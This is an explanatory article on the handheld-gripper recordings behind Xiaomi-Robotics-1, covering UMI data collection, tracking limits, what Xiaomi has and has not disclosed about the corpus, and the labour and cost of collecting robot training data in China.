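# The 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1

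## How a handheld gripper records data for robots

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a neural network that controls robots using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi (2026) introduced it on 16 July 2026. Its training began with more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, businesses, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. The people made these recordings without robots, using a type of handheld gripper called UMI, after the Universal Manipulation Interface, which a group at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute published in 2024.

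### What a robot model learns from

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the name to RT-2, a Google model from 2023. Developers of a VLA model start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to connect pictures with words, and train it further until it puts out robot movements. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, the result is a policy

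$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for the robot's own state, such as the present position of its arm. $A_t$ is a chunk of $H$ future movements. Predicting several movements at once keeps small errors from piling up step by step.

The model is trained by imitation. Developers give it the images and instruction from one moment in a recording, then adjust it so that its predictions come closer to the movements that followed. The recording therefore has to contain the movements as numbers, matched in time to the images. Roboticists call such a time-ordered record a trajectory, and one continuous recording an episode.

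Text needs no such preparation, because a language model learns by predicting the next word, which is already on the page. Video is also plentiful. Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many clips of people cooking and folding laundry. But these clips don't include measurements of where the hands moved in three dimensions, and Goldberg considers the paths that software can recover from flat video too imprecise for robot learning. Simulators can generate any amount of movement data, but he finds them unreliable for handling objects because friction and small deformations at the point of contact are so hard to model.

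### Teleoperation

The established way to record pictures and movements together is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while a computer logs its cameras and motors. Some operators move a small replica of the arm, which the real arm copies. Others use virtual-reality controllers or a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the user pushes and twists. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot training data, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) rank teleoperation data as the most directly usable kind because the robot that made the movements can repeat them.

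Teleoperation is expensive because each hour of recording takes a robot, an operator and someone to put the objects back after every attempt, plus maintenance and safety supervision. DROID, a well-known 2024 dataset collected with VR controllers, has 76,000 trajectories totaling 350 hours. AgiBot World Beta, from 2025, has a million trajectories totaling 2,976 hours. Xiaomi's technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), describes teleoperation as slow, costly and dependent on hardware, and its data as tending to repeat a narrow range of tasks and places.

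Teleoperated data also fit only one embodiment, or robot body. An arm with seven joints cannot follow a log of joint angles from an arm with six. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced UMI, adds that teleoperation limits where a team can collect data, because a real robot has to be present.

### The original UMI gripper

Chi and colleagues built a handheld gripper that records data without a robot. It has 3D-printed parallel jaws with soft fingers and a trigger, weighs 780 grams, and carries one sensor, a GoPro sports camera. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost $298. Other groups had built handheld grippers before, but their recordings had been useful for little beyond grasping and slow pick-and-place work, partly because the software tracked the hand's motion too imprecisely.

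The camera sits at the wrist and looks past the fingers through a fisheye lens with a 155-degree field of view. An ordinary lens this close to the work would miss most of the surroundings. When the team cropped its recordings to 69 degrees, about the width of an iPhone's picture, and trained again, the robot placed an espresso cup correctly on its saucer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 with the full view. Two small mirrors at the edges of the picture show the object from other angles, which gives some indication of depth. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials without mirrors, 17 with raw mirror images and 20 when software flipped those images the right way round. Differences of that size could be luck, so the benefit of the mirrors is less certain than that of the wide view.

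After recording, software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video using SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). It tracks distinctive points in the scene from frame to frame and computes both where they are and how the camera moved. Video from a single camera isn't enough to determine scale, because a short movement past near objects looks the same as a long one past distant objects. The software therefore also uses the GoPro's accelerometer and gyroscope, which provide the scale and help it keep tracking when the video briefly blurs. Before recording in a new place, the collector spends about a minute sweeping the gripper around to build a map, and the software locates every later demonstration in that map. The camera is rigidly attached to the gripper, so its path also gives the end-effector pose, which is the gripper's position and orientation, whether a robot or a person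 is holding it. Chi and colleagues checked the results against a motion-capture system and found an average error of 6.1 millimetres and 3.5 degrees.

With two grippers, the common map also gives the position of one hand relative to the other. When the team withheld that information, the robot's successful attempts at folding a sweater fell from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. It typically failed because one arm grasped the hem too early or too late.

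The same video also shows how far the jaws are open. The fingers have printed square markers, and the distance between the markers in the image gives the width of the opening. UMI records this width continuously, whereas several earlier systems recorded only whether the gripper was open or closed. The difference matters when tossing a ball into a bin, because the moment of release depends on the ball's width.

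### From the hand to the robot

The robot has the same fingers as the handheld gripper, with the same camera in the same position behind them. Chi and colleagues call the two views almost indistinguishable. This similarity lets a model trained only on images from the handheld gripper work with images from a robot.

Timing needs more care. On the handheld gripper, picture, motion and jaw width all come from one video file and agree exactly. On a robot, the image reaches the computer late, the arm reports its position with a different delay, and both arm and gripper take time to carry out a command. Chi and colleagues measured each delay separately. Their software then works in three steps:

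1. It takes the time at which the camera captured each image and estimates, by interpolation, where the arm and gripper were at that time.
2. It throws away the first few predicted movements, whose moment has passed by the time the model has finished computing.
3. It sends the remaining commands early, by as much as the arm or gripper lags.

The team tested these corrections by having the robot toss objects into bins beyond its reach. With the corrections, 105 of 120 objects landed in the right bin. Without them, the same model got only 69 in, mainly because the arm moved jerkily and the gripper let go at the wrong moment.

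The last choice is which coordinates to use. A position recorded in a café is useless to a robot in a laboratory, so UMI expresses the coming movements relative to the gripper's current pose, as distances to move and angles to turn. In the cup task, this version succeeded in all 20 trials. A version that expressed each step relative to the previous one succeeded in 16, because its errors add up, and one that used fixed room coordinates succeeded in only 5. Chi and colleagues attribute that last result to inaccurate calibration between the map and the robot. They grant that better calibration could in theory close the gap, but nobody will have done that calibration in a stranger's kitchen. Relative movements also transfer between robots. The same trained model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a second make of arm.

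### The 2024 tests of speed and of unseen places

Chi and colleagues spent 15 minutes collecting demonstrations with each of three methods: a bare hand, the UMI gripper and teleoperation. The 15 minutes included time spent resetting objects and clearing robot faults. In the cup task, the gripper was more than three times as fast as teleoperation and 48 percent as fast as a bare hand. In the tossing task, teleoperation did not produce one successful demonstration. The teleoperators used a SpaceMouse, however, so these results may not hold for faster rigs such as replica arms. *A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with 2.0 to 3.1 demonstrations a minute using a printed glove and a head-worn camera, against 1.6 by teleoperation on the same task, or 1.25 to 1.9 times as fast. Besides being faster per person, handheld grippers let many people collect data at once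 without any robots.

The other test measured whether recordings from many places would help a robot work in a new one. Three people took UMI grippers to 30 locations, including homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots, and recorded 1,400 demonstrations of the cup task in 12 person-hours, or about one every 31 seconds. The team then tested the robot in two places that were not in the training data: a metal table outside a busy café and a black fountain with water running over its top. The robot succeeded in 43 of 60 trials (71.7 percent) and did about as well with two unfamiliar cups as with familiar ones. A model trained only on laboratory recordings failed every trial, and the arm did not move toward the cup.

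This result was unusual for imitation learning in early 2024, and much of the argument for collecting data with handheld devices rested on it. However, it covers only one task, and the larger set had 1,400 demonstrations while the laboratory set had 305, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more places from the effect of more data.

### A worked example: a cup on a shelf

Suppose a person uses a UMI gripper to pick a cup off a table and put it on a shelf. She starts the camera, does the task and stops recording, which makes one episode of about six seconds. At ten samples a second, the rate Chi and colleagues used for slow tasks, the processed episode has about 60 instants. Each has an image, three numbers for the gripper's position, its orientation, and one number for how far the jaws are open. The table shows five of these instants, with invented values. The gripper stays level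 throughout, so the orientation never changes.

| Time | What the image shows | Position: right, forward, up (cm from start) | Jaw opening (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Cup on the table ahead | 0, 0, 0 | 80 |
| 2.0 s | Fingers closed on the cup | 0, 25, −5 | 66 |
| 4.0 s | Cup in the fingers, shelf ahead | 10, 35, 40 | 66 |
| 5.0 s | Cup standing on the shelf, fingers still closed | 10, 45, 38 | 66 |
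| 5.5 s | Cup on the shelf, fingers open | 10, 45, 38 | 80 |

No motor moved the gripper, so the episode contains no commands and the later poses have to serve as the actions. Given the image at 4.0 seconds, the model must predict where the gripper went next. One second later, it was 10 centimetres further forward and 2 centimetres lower, relative to its pose at 4.0 seconds. A robot with a gripper in a similar position in front of a similar shelf can make the same movement, and its control software calculates which joints to turn.

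The recording also lacks a description of the task, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Chi and colleagues didn't need one because they trained a separate model for each task. A VLA model needs a description, so a person or a program has to add it afterwards.

### What the recording leaves out

The original UMI gripper has no force or touch sensors, so the episode doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed, how heavy the cup was, or when it touched the shelf. The jaw opening gives some indication of grip force, because the soft fingers bend when they squeeze and the jaws close a little further than the width of the object. If the cup is 70 millimetres wide, an opening of 66 millimetres implies some pressure, and a robot with identical fingers that closes to 66 millimetres will squeeze about as hard. The contact between cup and shelf shows up only in the picture. That may be enough for setting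 down a cup, but probably not for pushing a tight plug into a socket, where the force rises while the picture hardly changes. Some later designs add touch sensors.

Handheld grippers also capture depth poorly. *FastUMI* (Zhaxizhuoma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a redesign of the UMI gripper and reports a test in which a model had to open a rice cooker by pressing a button precisely. The model succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts with fisheye images alone, and in 14 of 15 when it also had depth maps that software had estimated from the same images.

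Ye and colleagues point out that this whole family of devices also doesn't record joint angles. A robot can often bring its gripper to a given pose with its elbow in several places, and a UMI trajectory doesn't specify which to use. The gripper's shape also limits the data. According to *YUBI* (2026), which presents a slimmer, finger-operated device, UMI's bulky jaws hide small parts from view and crowd the workspace.

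### When tracking fails, and how later devices changed it

SLAM needs visible texture that stays still, and it often loses this when the gripper handles objects, such as when it comes down toward a bare tabletop or a cupboard door swings across the view. *TouchGuide* (2026) shows paths from a SLAM-based UMI gripper with sudden jumps near tabletops and in front of plain backgrounds, and tracking can fail completely when too few points remain. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites an earlier project, exUMI, in which fewer than 60 percent of recordings with the original design survived processing. The makers of YUBI ran an offline test of UMI-style tracking, and all 198 runs lost enough frames for UMI's rules to discard the demonstration, although the test only approximates the checks in the original software.

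FastUMI, by Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, keeps the GoPro for pictures and adds a RealSense T265 to track the gripper's pose. The T265 is an off-the-shelf module with its own cameras and motion sensors, and it reports its pose 200 times a second. It removes the need for UMI's own SLAM software and the calibration that goes with it, but the data from the two devices must be synchronized. The GoPro takes 60 frames a second, and the software keeps every third frame, pairs it with the pose closest in time, and stores 20 matched pairs a second. In the stored files, the action column repeats the pose column.

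The jaw opening still comes from markers in the picture. If $d$ is the distance between the markers in pixels, $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are its values with the jaws closed and fully open, and $G_{\max}$ is the widest physical opening, then the width is

$$W = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} \times G_{\max}$$

When only one marker is visible, the software treats the other as its mirror image, and when both are hidden, it fills in a value. Some numbers in such a dataset are therefore estimates.

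The new tracker made collection simpler, but the reported errors show no gain in accuracy. Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues measured average errors of 10.5 millimetres for picking up a cup, 17.7 for opening a container and about 23 for putting a drink can into a cabinet, where the walls blocked the sensor's view. Chi and colleagues reported 6.1 millimetres, but on different tasks, so the figures cannot be used to rank the devices. The T265 also drifts after sudden movements, and the collector then has to restart it in a known position or bring it back to a landmark on the table. FastUMI did increase the amount of data. By the time Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2025) presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning, their public dataset had grown from 10,000 demonstrations to more than 15,000, over 24 tasks.

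Designers have since tried many other trackers. *UMI-3D* (2026) lists devices that take their pose from a virtual-reality headset or an iPhone, and warns that timing errors arise whenever the tracker and camera are separate. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) uses head-worn cameras that follow markers on the hand devices, and reports that 98 percent of trajectories are successfully reconstructed. That figure and exUMI's 60 percent come from different teams using different criteria, but the success rate has almost certainly improved. Errors that nobody notices are more worrying. YUBI relies on a Quest headset for tracking, and in one of its trials the reported position was off by up to 129 millimetres for about 3.6 seconds while the headset still listed the controller as tracked. Only a motion-capture system running alongside revealed the error, and people who collect data in homes and shops do not have one.

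Even with perfect tracking, a robot cannot copy some human movements. A person can reach around a corner or lean over a table where an arm on a fixed base would run out of joint travel. Chi and colleagues therefore drop every demonstration that the robot could not follow, once they know which robot it is and where it stands. In *HandUMI* (2026), three people recorded 641 usable attempts at folding a towel, and the team dropped 79 (12 percent) because the motion would have turned the base of its PiPER arm too far. In simulation, other arms could follow between 64 and all 79 of the rejected motions, so a recording useless for one robot may suit another. The remaining 562 episodes came to 112 minutes, out of about five hours of collecting.

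## What Xiaomi has disclosed about the corpus

Xiaomi's pre-training corpus, the recordings that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learned from first, contains over 100,000 hours of data. That is more than 50,000 times as long as the 112 minutes of towel recordings in HandUMI. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, also mentions offices among the recording sites, and egocentric cameras alongside the UMI grippers. Egocentric cameras are usually worn on the head and film roughly what the wearer sees.

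On its project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi adds that the recordings cover more than 1,700 scenarios. Xiaomi's illustration of the dataset, reproduced in The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*, lists 2.4 million episodes and more than 260 tasks. It also includes word clouds of the objects and verbs in the corpus, which show roughly which words are common but don't give hours.

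### What the totals imply

Dividing 100,000 hours by each of the three counts gives these averages. Xiaomi rounds all its totals, so the results are approximate.

| Unit | Number in the corpus | Average recording time |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 2.4 million | 2.5 minutes |
| Scenario | 1,700 | 59 hours |
| Task | 260 | 385 hours |

Xiaomi's episodes average 2.5 minutes, which is long for robot data. Trajectories average 17 seconds in DROID and 11 seconds in AgiBot World Beta. A person can move a cup from a table to a shelf in six seconds and clear the table in 2.5 minutes, so many of Xiaomi's episodes probably contain several actions in a row. Because its episodes are longer, the corpus has about 34 times as many hours as AgiBot World Beta but only 2.4 times as many episodes. Hours are the fairer measure here, since Xiaomi's software cuts the recordings into short clips before training, but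 they can include time when the hands were waiting or searching for something.

The average per scenario is harder to interpret because Xiaomi does not define "scenario". The Decoder's caption uses "environments" instead, which suggests separate places. If each scenario were one address, the average would be 59 hours of recording per address, or more than a week of full-time work. That is plausible for a workshop or a supermarket, but less so for hundreds of private homes. If a scenario is a kind of setting, such as a restaurant kitchen, then one scenario could include many addresses, and the corpus would cover far more than 1,700 places. By comparison, Chi and colleagues spent 12 person-hours on 30 locations, an average of 24 minutes at each.

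"Task" is just as vague. Spending 385 hours on a task like opening a drawer would be very repetitive, while a task like tidying a kitchen could involve hundreds of different movements in that time.

Even with clear definitions, averages would not show how evenly the hours are spread across scenarios. If 170 of the 1,700 scenarios supplied nine-tenths of the hours, they would have about 530 hours each and the other 1,530 about 6.5 hours each, but the average would still be 59. Xiaomi has not published the distribution, so the number of scenarios could make the corpus look more varied than it is.

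The totals also don't show which tasks people recorded in which scenarios. The 260 tasks and 1,700 scenarios allow 442,000 pairings, and the corpus surely contains only a small part of them. The pairings matter for learning to work in new places. If people recorded shoe tidying in only five homes, a robot would see shoe cabinets from only those five, however many other homes supplied recordings of dishwashing.

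Xiaomi does not say how much of the data comes from homes and how much from other places. It tested the model in unfamiliar places on storing shoes, packing bags, organizing tables and tidying sofas, which are mostly household jobs. Training on grasping in factories may well help with these, but nobody outside Xiaomi can tell how many of the 100,000 hours resemble the tests.

### The smaller dataset for post-training

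After pre-training the model on the UMI corpus, Xiaomi adapted it to real robots and ordinary instructions with a second dataset about a tenth of the size. The technical report describes this second dataset as both "over 10k" and "about 10,000" hours long. *小米扔深水炸弹* ("Xiaomi drops a depth charge"), an article by 三北 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, puts it at about 11,000.

The largest part is over 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's own robot data, collected in real homes with two-armed robots and mobile manipulators (robot arms on a wheeled base) doing jobs such as tidying a sofa, sorting a shoe cabinet and putting away kitchenware. At least 1,000 more hours are UMI recordings in which people marked where each task starts and ends and wrote an instruction for it. The rest comes from open robot datasets, including Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID. Xiaomi does not say how many hours it took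 from these, so it is unclear from the breakdown which total is right. The open datasets would account for about 1,800 hours if the total is 10,000, or 2,800 if it is 11,000.

Xiaomi did not sample these parts in proportion to their length during training. The next table compares each part's share of the hours, assuming a total of 10,000, with its share of the training samples. Xiaomi included the image-and-text data to keep the model from losing what it had learned from the web.

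| Part of the post-training data | Hours | Share of hours | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own robot data | over 7,200 | 72% | 85% |
| Hand-annotated UMI data | over 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Open robot datasets | about 1,800 (by subtraction) | 18% | 5% |
| Image-and-text data | none | none | 5% |

An hour of Xiaomi's own robot data therefore counted about four times as much as an hour from the open datasets. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to run the model on Xiaomi's own robots, but it also made the second stage depend heavily on data that nobody else has.

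On the project page, Xiaomi describes its approach as UMI pre-training combined with "a modest amount of real-robot data". That amount, 7,200 hours, is small next to the 100,000 hours of handheld recordings, but it is 2.4 times the size of AgiBot World Beta and about 20 times that of DROID, both published by other groups. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was pre-trained on the much broader handheld data and then trained on a large robot dataset.

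Xiaomi's printed examples from the 1,000 hours of hand-annotated UMI data give some idea of what people recorded. In one, a person puts a brown bottle on a refrigerator shelf with the left hand and a bag of food beside it with the right. Others show someone moving a pink pillow along a sofa, sorting packaged snacks into a clear box on a shelf, and wiping a white sports shoe. Several instructions name the hand, so people must have worked with a gripper in each hand. Xiaomi doesn't say whether the 1,000 hours are part of the 100,000, so adding the two datasets together could count some recordings twice.

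### What the previous model learned from

Five months earlier, in February, Xiaomi introduced a robot model pre-trained on quite different data. According to the model's paper, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), that data combined trajectories from several kinds of robot with image-and-text data. The technology site Notebookcheck reports about 200 million robot movements and over 80 million image-and-text examples.

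Movements can't be converted exactly into hours, but if a "movement" means one time step in a recording, 200 million of them would be about 5,600 hours at ten steps a second, or 1,900 hours at thirty. At either rate, the 100,000-hour corpus for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is many times larger.

The kind of data changed as well. The earlier model was based on robot trajectories, which Xiaomi-Robotics-1 uses only in its second stage, after the handheld recordings. Xiaomi reused the earlier model's image-and-text collection in pre-training, with one sample for every nine from the UMI corpus. Comparing the two models therefore cannot isolate the effect of more hours, because the source of the hours also changed.

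### What remains undisclosed

Xiaomi explains its model and training method in detail, down to the formulas, but says little about where the recordings came from. The technical report does not state:

- who made the recordings, how many people took part, or over what period
- whether Xiaomi bought any of the recordings from suppliers
- how the devices tracked the position of the hand
- how many recordings Xiaomi rejected, and whether the 100,000 hours are the total before or after rejection
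- what the residents of private homes agreed to, and whether anyone removed faces or documents from the video

The copy of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on the company's website in October 2026 had the same description of the pre-training data and no further details about how the data were collected.

The report lists 33 contributors and thanks another 21 people by name. If these 54 people had recorded all 100,000 hours, each would have recorded for about 1,850 hours, close to a full working year, so many other people must have taken part. Assuming one person produces four hours of recordings in a working day, the corpus took 25,000 working days, such as 100 people for 250 days or 250 people for 100. The publication dates of the two models don't show how long the recording took, since Xiaomi could have started long before it published Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

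Xiaomi's wording leaves open whether it bought recordings. It says it "collected" the 7,200 hours of robot data but "curated" the UMI corpus, which could mean it selected from recordings made by others. The word is weak evidence of that, because Xiaomi also uses "curate" for the post-training dataset, most of which is its own. Neither the technical report nor the article by 三北 names a supplier or a collection site.

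三北 describes the UMI device as self-developed, while Xiaomi cites the public design by Chi and colleagues. Both can be true, since Xiaomi makes consumer electronics and could easily have built its own version of that design. But building its own device would not prove that Xiaomi's own staff did the recording, since a company can lend its devices to a contractor.

The tracking method matters more than the origin of the device because the model learns tracking errors along with the movements. Small random errors may largely cancel out over 100,000 hours. But if a device always drifts in the same situation, such as when the hand reaches into a cupboard, the same error would recur throughout the corpus, and collecting more hours would not correct it.

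It is also unclear whether Xiaomi counts raw or usable hours. The company calls them hours of trajectories and says that it labelled all of them automatically, which suggests that they had already been through some processing. Xiaomi says that it cut idle stretches from the post-training data but doesn't say so for the UMI corpus, so the 100,000 hours may include pauses. If the total is for raw recordings and Xiaomi lost as large a share as the exUMI project did, it would have fewer than 60,000 usable hours, though a newer tracker would probably lose far less data. If the total is for usable hours, the people collecting the data recorded more than 100,000.

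A head-mounted camera films whatever the wearer looks at, including family photographs, letters and other people in the room. Xiaomi may well have obtained permission and blurred what was private, but it has not published the terms of consent.

### The August release and what outsiders can check

In July, Xiaomi promised to release code and model checkpoints (files of trained weights), but not the data. On 5 August 2026 it announced that the model was open source. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the release covers the steps from post-training on real robots to running the model, includes code for benchmark evaluations, and has pages on GitHub and Hugging Face. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网科技) describes the same scope in *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026). Neither article specifies a licence, lists the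 checkpoints, or mentions a release of the corpus.

The list of robotics research on Xiaomi's website in September also didn't include any dataset. That fits the company's earlier practice. On 1 May, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page offered six versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (the pre-trained model and five adapted to simulation benchmarks) but no public datasets.

Anyone with the weights and the evaluation code can test the finished model. A laboratory can run the simulation benchmarks and compare its scores with Xiaomi's, or adapt the model to its own robot and try it in a home Xiaomi has never visited. The second test would be especially useful, because Xiaomi chose the places for its own robot trials. A good result would show that the model works, but not whether the corpus has 100,000 usable hours or 60,000, or how those hours are spread over places and tasks.

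Outsiders also can't repeat the pre-training. A team with its own UMI recordings could try to rebuild the procedure from the technical report, which gives the network structure, training objective and data mix. But because the recordings would differ, a different result would not show that Xiaomi's was wrong. Outsiders can't repeat the scaling experiments for the same reason. Xiaomi ran these on about 20,000 hours of UMI data and does not explain how it chose those hours. If it picked the cleanest or most varied recordings, the remaining 80,000 hours could be less useful per hour.

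Outsiders also cannot check how new the test environments were. Xiaomi reports that the rooms and objects in its robot trials did not appear in training, but a new room can still closely resemble one in the corpus. The Decoder describes a similar dispute from April 2026 over π0.7, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The company had presented the model as able to generalize, and critics objected that it might be drawing on similar examples from its training data. In The Decoder's view, Xiaomi's emphasis on data makes this question harder to resolve. Searching the corpus for near matches to the test rooms would help considerably, but at present only Xiaomi can do that. Some other questions could be answered without access to private video. For example, a table of usable hours by place and task would show how varied the corpus is.

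## What data collectors and suppliers report

Xiaomi has not said who made its recordings, and there is no evidence that any of the collectors or suppliers who spoke to the Chinese press in 2026 worked on them. But their accounts show what this work is like elsewhere in the industry and roughly what recording 100,000 hours would require.

The most detailed testimony about handheld grippers is in *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I teach robots"), published in October on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). Reporters from the outlet Dingjiao One interviewed four collectors and the head of a collection firm. Between them, the five had steered real robots through VR headsets, used UMI grippers, and filmed their bare hands with cameras on the head or chest. Chinese firms call the bare-hand recordings "Ego" data. Much of the industry's recent growth has been in Ego, so many published figures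 on pay and output do not come from UMI work. Five people are also too few to give an average, and although they know their own wages and hours, they do not know how much of their work reached a model.

### A shift with two grippers

Xiao Sun, aged 22, took a part-time job last summer at a data company in Shanxi province. The job was to fold clothes, sweep and wash dishes while wearing a VR headset and a charging backpack and holding a gripper in each hand. The company paid 120 yuan (about $17) for an eight-hour day shift and 135 for a night shift, six days a week. It required at least three usable hours a day and an "accuracy" of 85 percent, which probably means the share of recordings that passed review. Each video had to last at least two minutes. Clips with irregular movements, unclear pictures or poor light were sent back and didn't count.

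The company also insisted on variety, so Xiao Sun had to fold T-shirts, skirts and coats, each in its own way, and move between living room and bedroom. The grippers often failed to hold thin, soft fabric, and dropping a garment meant restarting the recording. Each item usually took more than ten repetitions, no two quite alike. Most of the staff were under 30, and many left within two weeks. The company later shortened its two-day training and expected newcomers to match experienced workers after a day. Xiao Sun left after a month because the pay didn't make up for the repetition and the aching shoulders, wrists and neck.

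Xiao Ran, a former headhunter in Chongqing, had used the same combination of headset, backpack and two grippers on an earlier project. Each gripper weighed 0.5 to 0.6 kilograms, less than the original UMI gripper, but a collector holds two of them for hours. Xiao Ran found them clumsy, developed a sore back and hands, and gave up after less than three weeks. Xiao Ran now records housework at home with a head camera.

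Some losses have nothing to do with the worker's skill. Song Yu, who runs a collection firm in Jiangsu province, lost several hundred hours of recordings because one parameter was wrong. Song does not name the parameter or the device. At three usable hours a shift, one person would need 100 shifts to replace 300 lost hours. Unlike a dropped shirt, a wrong setting can go unnoticed until someone checks the files.

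### Where the rest of the shift goes

If reviewers accept 85 percent of what a collector records, three usable hours require about three and a half hours of recording, which leaves four and a half hours of an eight-hour day for everything else. Li Zhe, who recorded dishwashing and table-setting in Guangzhou with a headset, had to stop every two hours to recharge it and usually finished the day with three or four usable hours.

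A reporter who worked trial shifts in Beijing describes more of these losses in 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* ("I do eight hours of housework a day as fuel for robots"). The firm used camera helmets and sensor gloves instead of grippers. One person wore the equipment while another adjusted the software. Putting on and calibrating the equipment took at least 15 minutes, so the pair lost almost half an hour when the wearer went to the toilet. On a day when the trackers kept disconnecting, setting up took nearly half the shift. New collectors produced two to three usable hours a day and skilled ones four to five. Gloves and grippers fail in different ways, but their daily totals are similar, so three usable hours a day is a reasonable figure for a rough calculation.

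易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sells herself to robots"), distinguishes the hours that people record, those that a platform accepts and those that the client finally accepts. A client may return a batch that passed the first check, after the supplier has paid the collectors and processed the video. A supplier that advertises 100,000 hours could mean any of these three totals.

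### The labour in 100,000 hours

Suppose a company hires people on Xiao Sun's terms to collect 100,000 usable hours. At three usable hours a shift, it would need about 33,300 shifts, or about 110 people working 300 days each. Their wages would come to about 4 million yuan, a little over half a million US dollars.

The only available figure for teleoperation comes from He He, a vice-president of JD Technology, part of the online retailer JD. He He said at an industry event that eight hours of teleoperation had yielded one usable hour a year earlier (张, 2026, *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*, National Business Daily). At that rate, the same company would need 100,000 shifts. The table applies Xiao Sun's day wage to every case, so only the output per shift differs.

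| Case | Usable hours per shift | Shifts for 100,000 hours | People working 300 days | Wages (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grippers, Xiao Sun's minimum | 3 | 33,300 | 111 | 4 |
| Beginner, lowest figure from Beijing | 2 | 50,000 | 167 | 6 |
| Skilled collector, highest figure from Beijing | 5 | 20,000 | 67 | 2.4 |
| Teleoperation, JD executive's figure | 1 | 100,000 | 333 | 12 |

The teleoperation row is the least certain because its figure comes from one executive's remark about the industry's past, and JD has an interest in the alternative. According to 易, JD plans to gather 10 million hours of human video within two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. The three-to-one ratio does roughly match the cup-task comparison by Chi and colleagues. With the smaller advantage that *A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need* reports, teleoperation would take roughly 42,000 to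 63,000 shifts.

Few of the people in these interviews would stay for 300 days. If everyone left after a month, or about 26 shifts, the company would have to recruit and train nearly 1,300 people to fill the 33,300 shifts. High turnover makes the work harder to manage and means beginners make a large share of the recordings. But the training data would also include more people's ways of doing the same task.

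Wages for collectors are only part of the cost. The calculation leaves out:

- recording devices, repairs and, for teleoperation, the robots
- recruitment, training, managers and labour agencies
- rooms, props and access to workplaces
- review, labelling and storage
- batches that fail after the collectors have been paid

The Beijing firm had 24 sets of equipment, which cost about 100,000 yuan each. It also told the reporter that it paid the labour agency 300 yuan per person per day, while the agency offered workers 200 yuan for a day shift. At 300 yuan for each of the 33,300 shifts, the labour bill would rise from 4 million to 10 million yuan. It would reach 20 million yuan if every device needed a second person at the computer.

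### What an hour sells for

Published prices suggest a similar range. In an article for The Paper, *具身数采隐性账本高昂* ("The high hidden costs of collecting robot data"), 喻 (2026) gives 100 to 200 yuan an hour for data collected with portable devices and no robot, and 500 to 1,000 for teleoperated data. 易 gives 100 to 300 for portable devices and the same range for teleoperation. Neither lists a separate price for UMI data, and the portable category also includes head cameras, which are simpler to use.

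At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, 100,000 hours of portable data would cost 10 to 30 million yuan. The same amount of teleoperated data would cost 50 to 100 million. Xiao Sun's wage works out at 40 yuan per usable hour, which is 13 to 40 percent of the price of portable data. Much of the rest of the price covers other costs. Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whom 喻 quotes, says an hour of Ego video costs at least 40 to 50 yuan to produce and about as much again to process. People have to cut long videos into separate tasks and describe each one. His team also keeps paying to store data it has no use for yet, because it can't bring itself to delete what it paid to collect.

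Cheap data can end up costing more if it is poorly collected or labelled. Li Minglei, a co-founder of the robotics start-up 深朴智能, told the same event that some data on the market was imprecise and badly labelled, and that his team had to put a lot of effort into sorting it after buying it. Li Yonglu cited an industry calculation in which a company spends 10 to 20 times the price of a usable hour on computing to train with it, and 30 times on later tuning and operation. He concluded that correcting one badly collected hour could cost 20 to 30 times as much as the hour itself. He gave no derivation, and the multiples must vary greatly with the size of the model, but companies do often find out whether data is useful only after they have paid to train on it.

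### Mifeng and the supply market

The data supplier Mifeng (觅蜂科技), which the robot maker AgiBot spun off in February 2026, marked the production of its 20,000th set of recording equipment on 31 August. Its chief executive, Yao Maoqing, told 张 that he expected the company to have 10 million hours of data by the end of the year. Mifeng's crowdsourcing devices record with a stereo camera and wrist cameras, so his forecast is mostly about Ego data.

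According to 易, Mifeng had produced just over a million hours by the end of August. To reach 10 million, it would have to add about 9 million in four months, or 74,000 hours a day. With 20,000 sets, that is 3.7 usable hours per set every day. A collector can manage that in a full shift, but Mifeng would need someone wearing every set every day, or many more sets. It would also have to collect data much faster than it did in the first month of trials of its crowdsourcing platform. The platform registered 20,000 users and received 13,000 task submissions that month, 张晓慧 (2026) reports for the Beijing News in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*.

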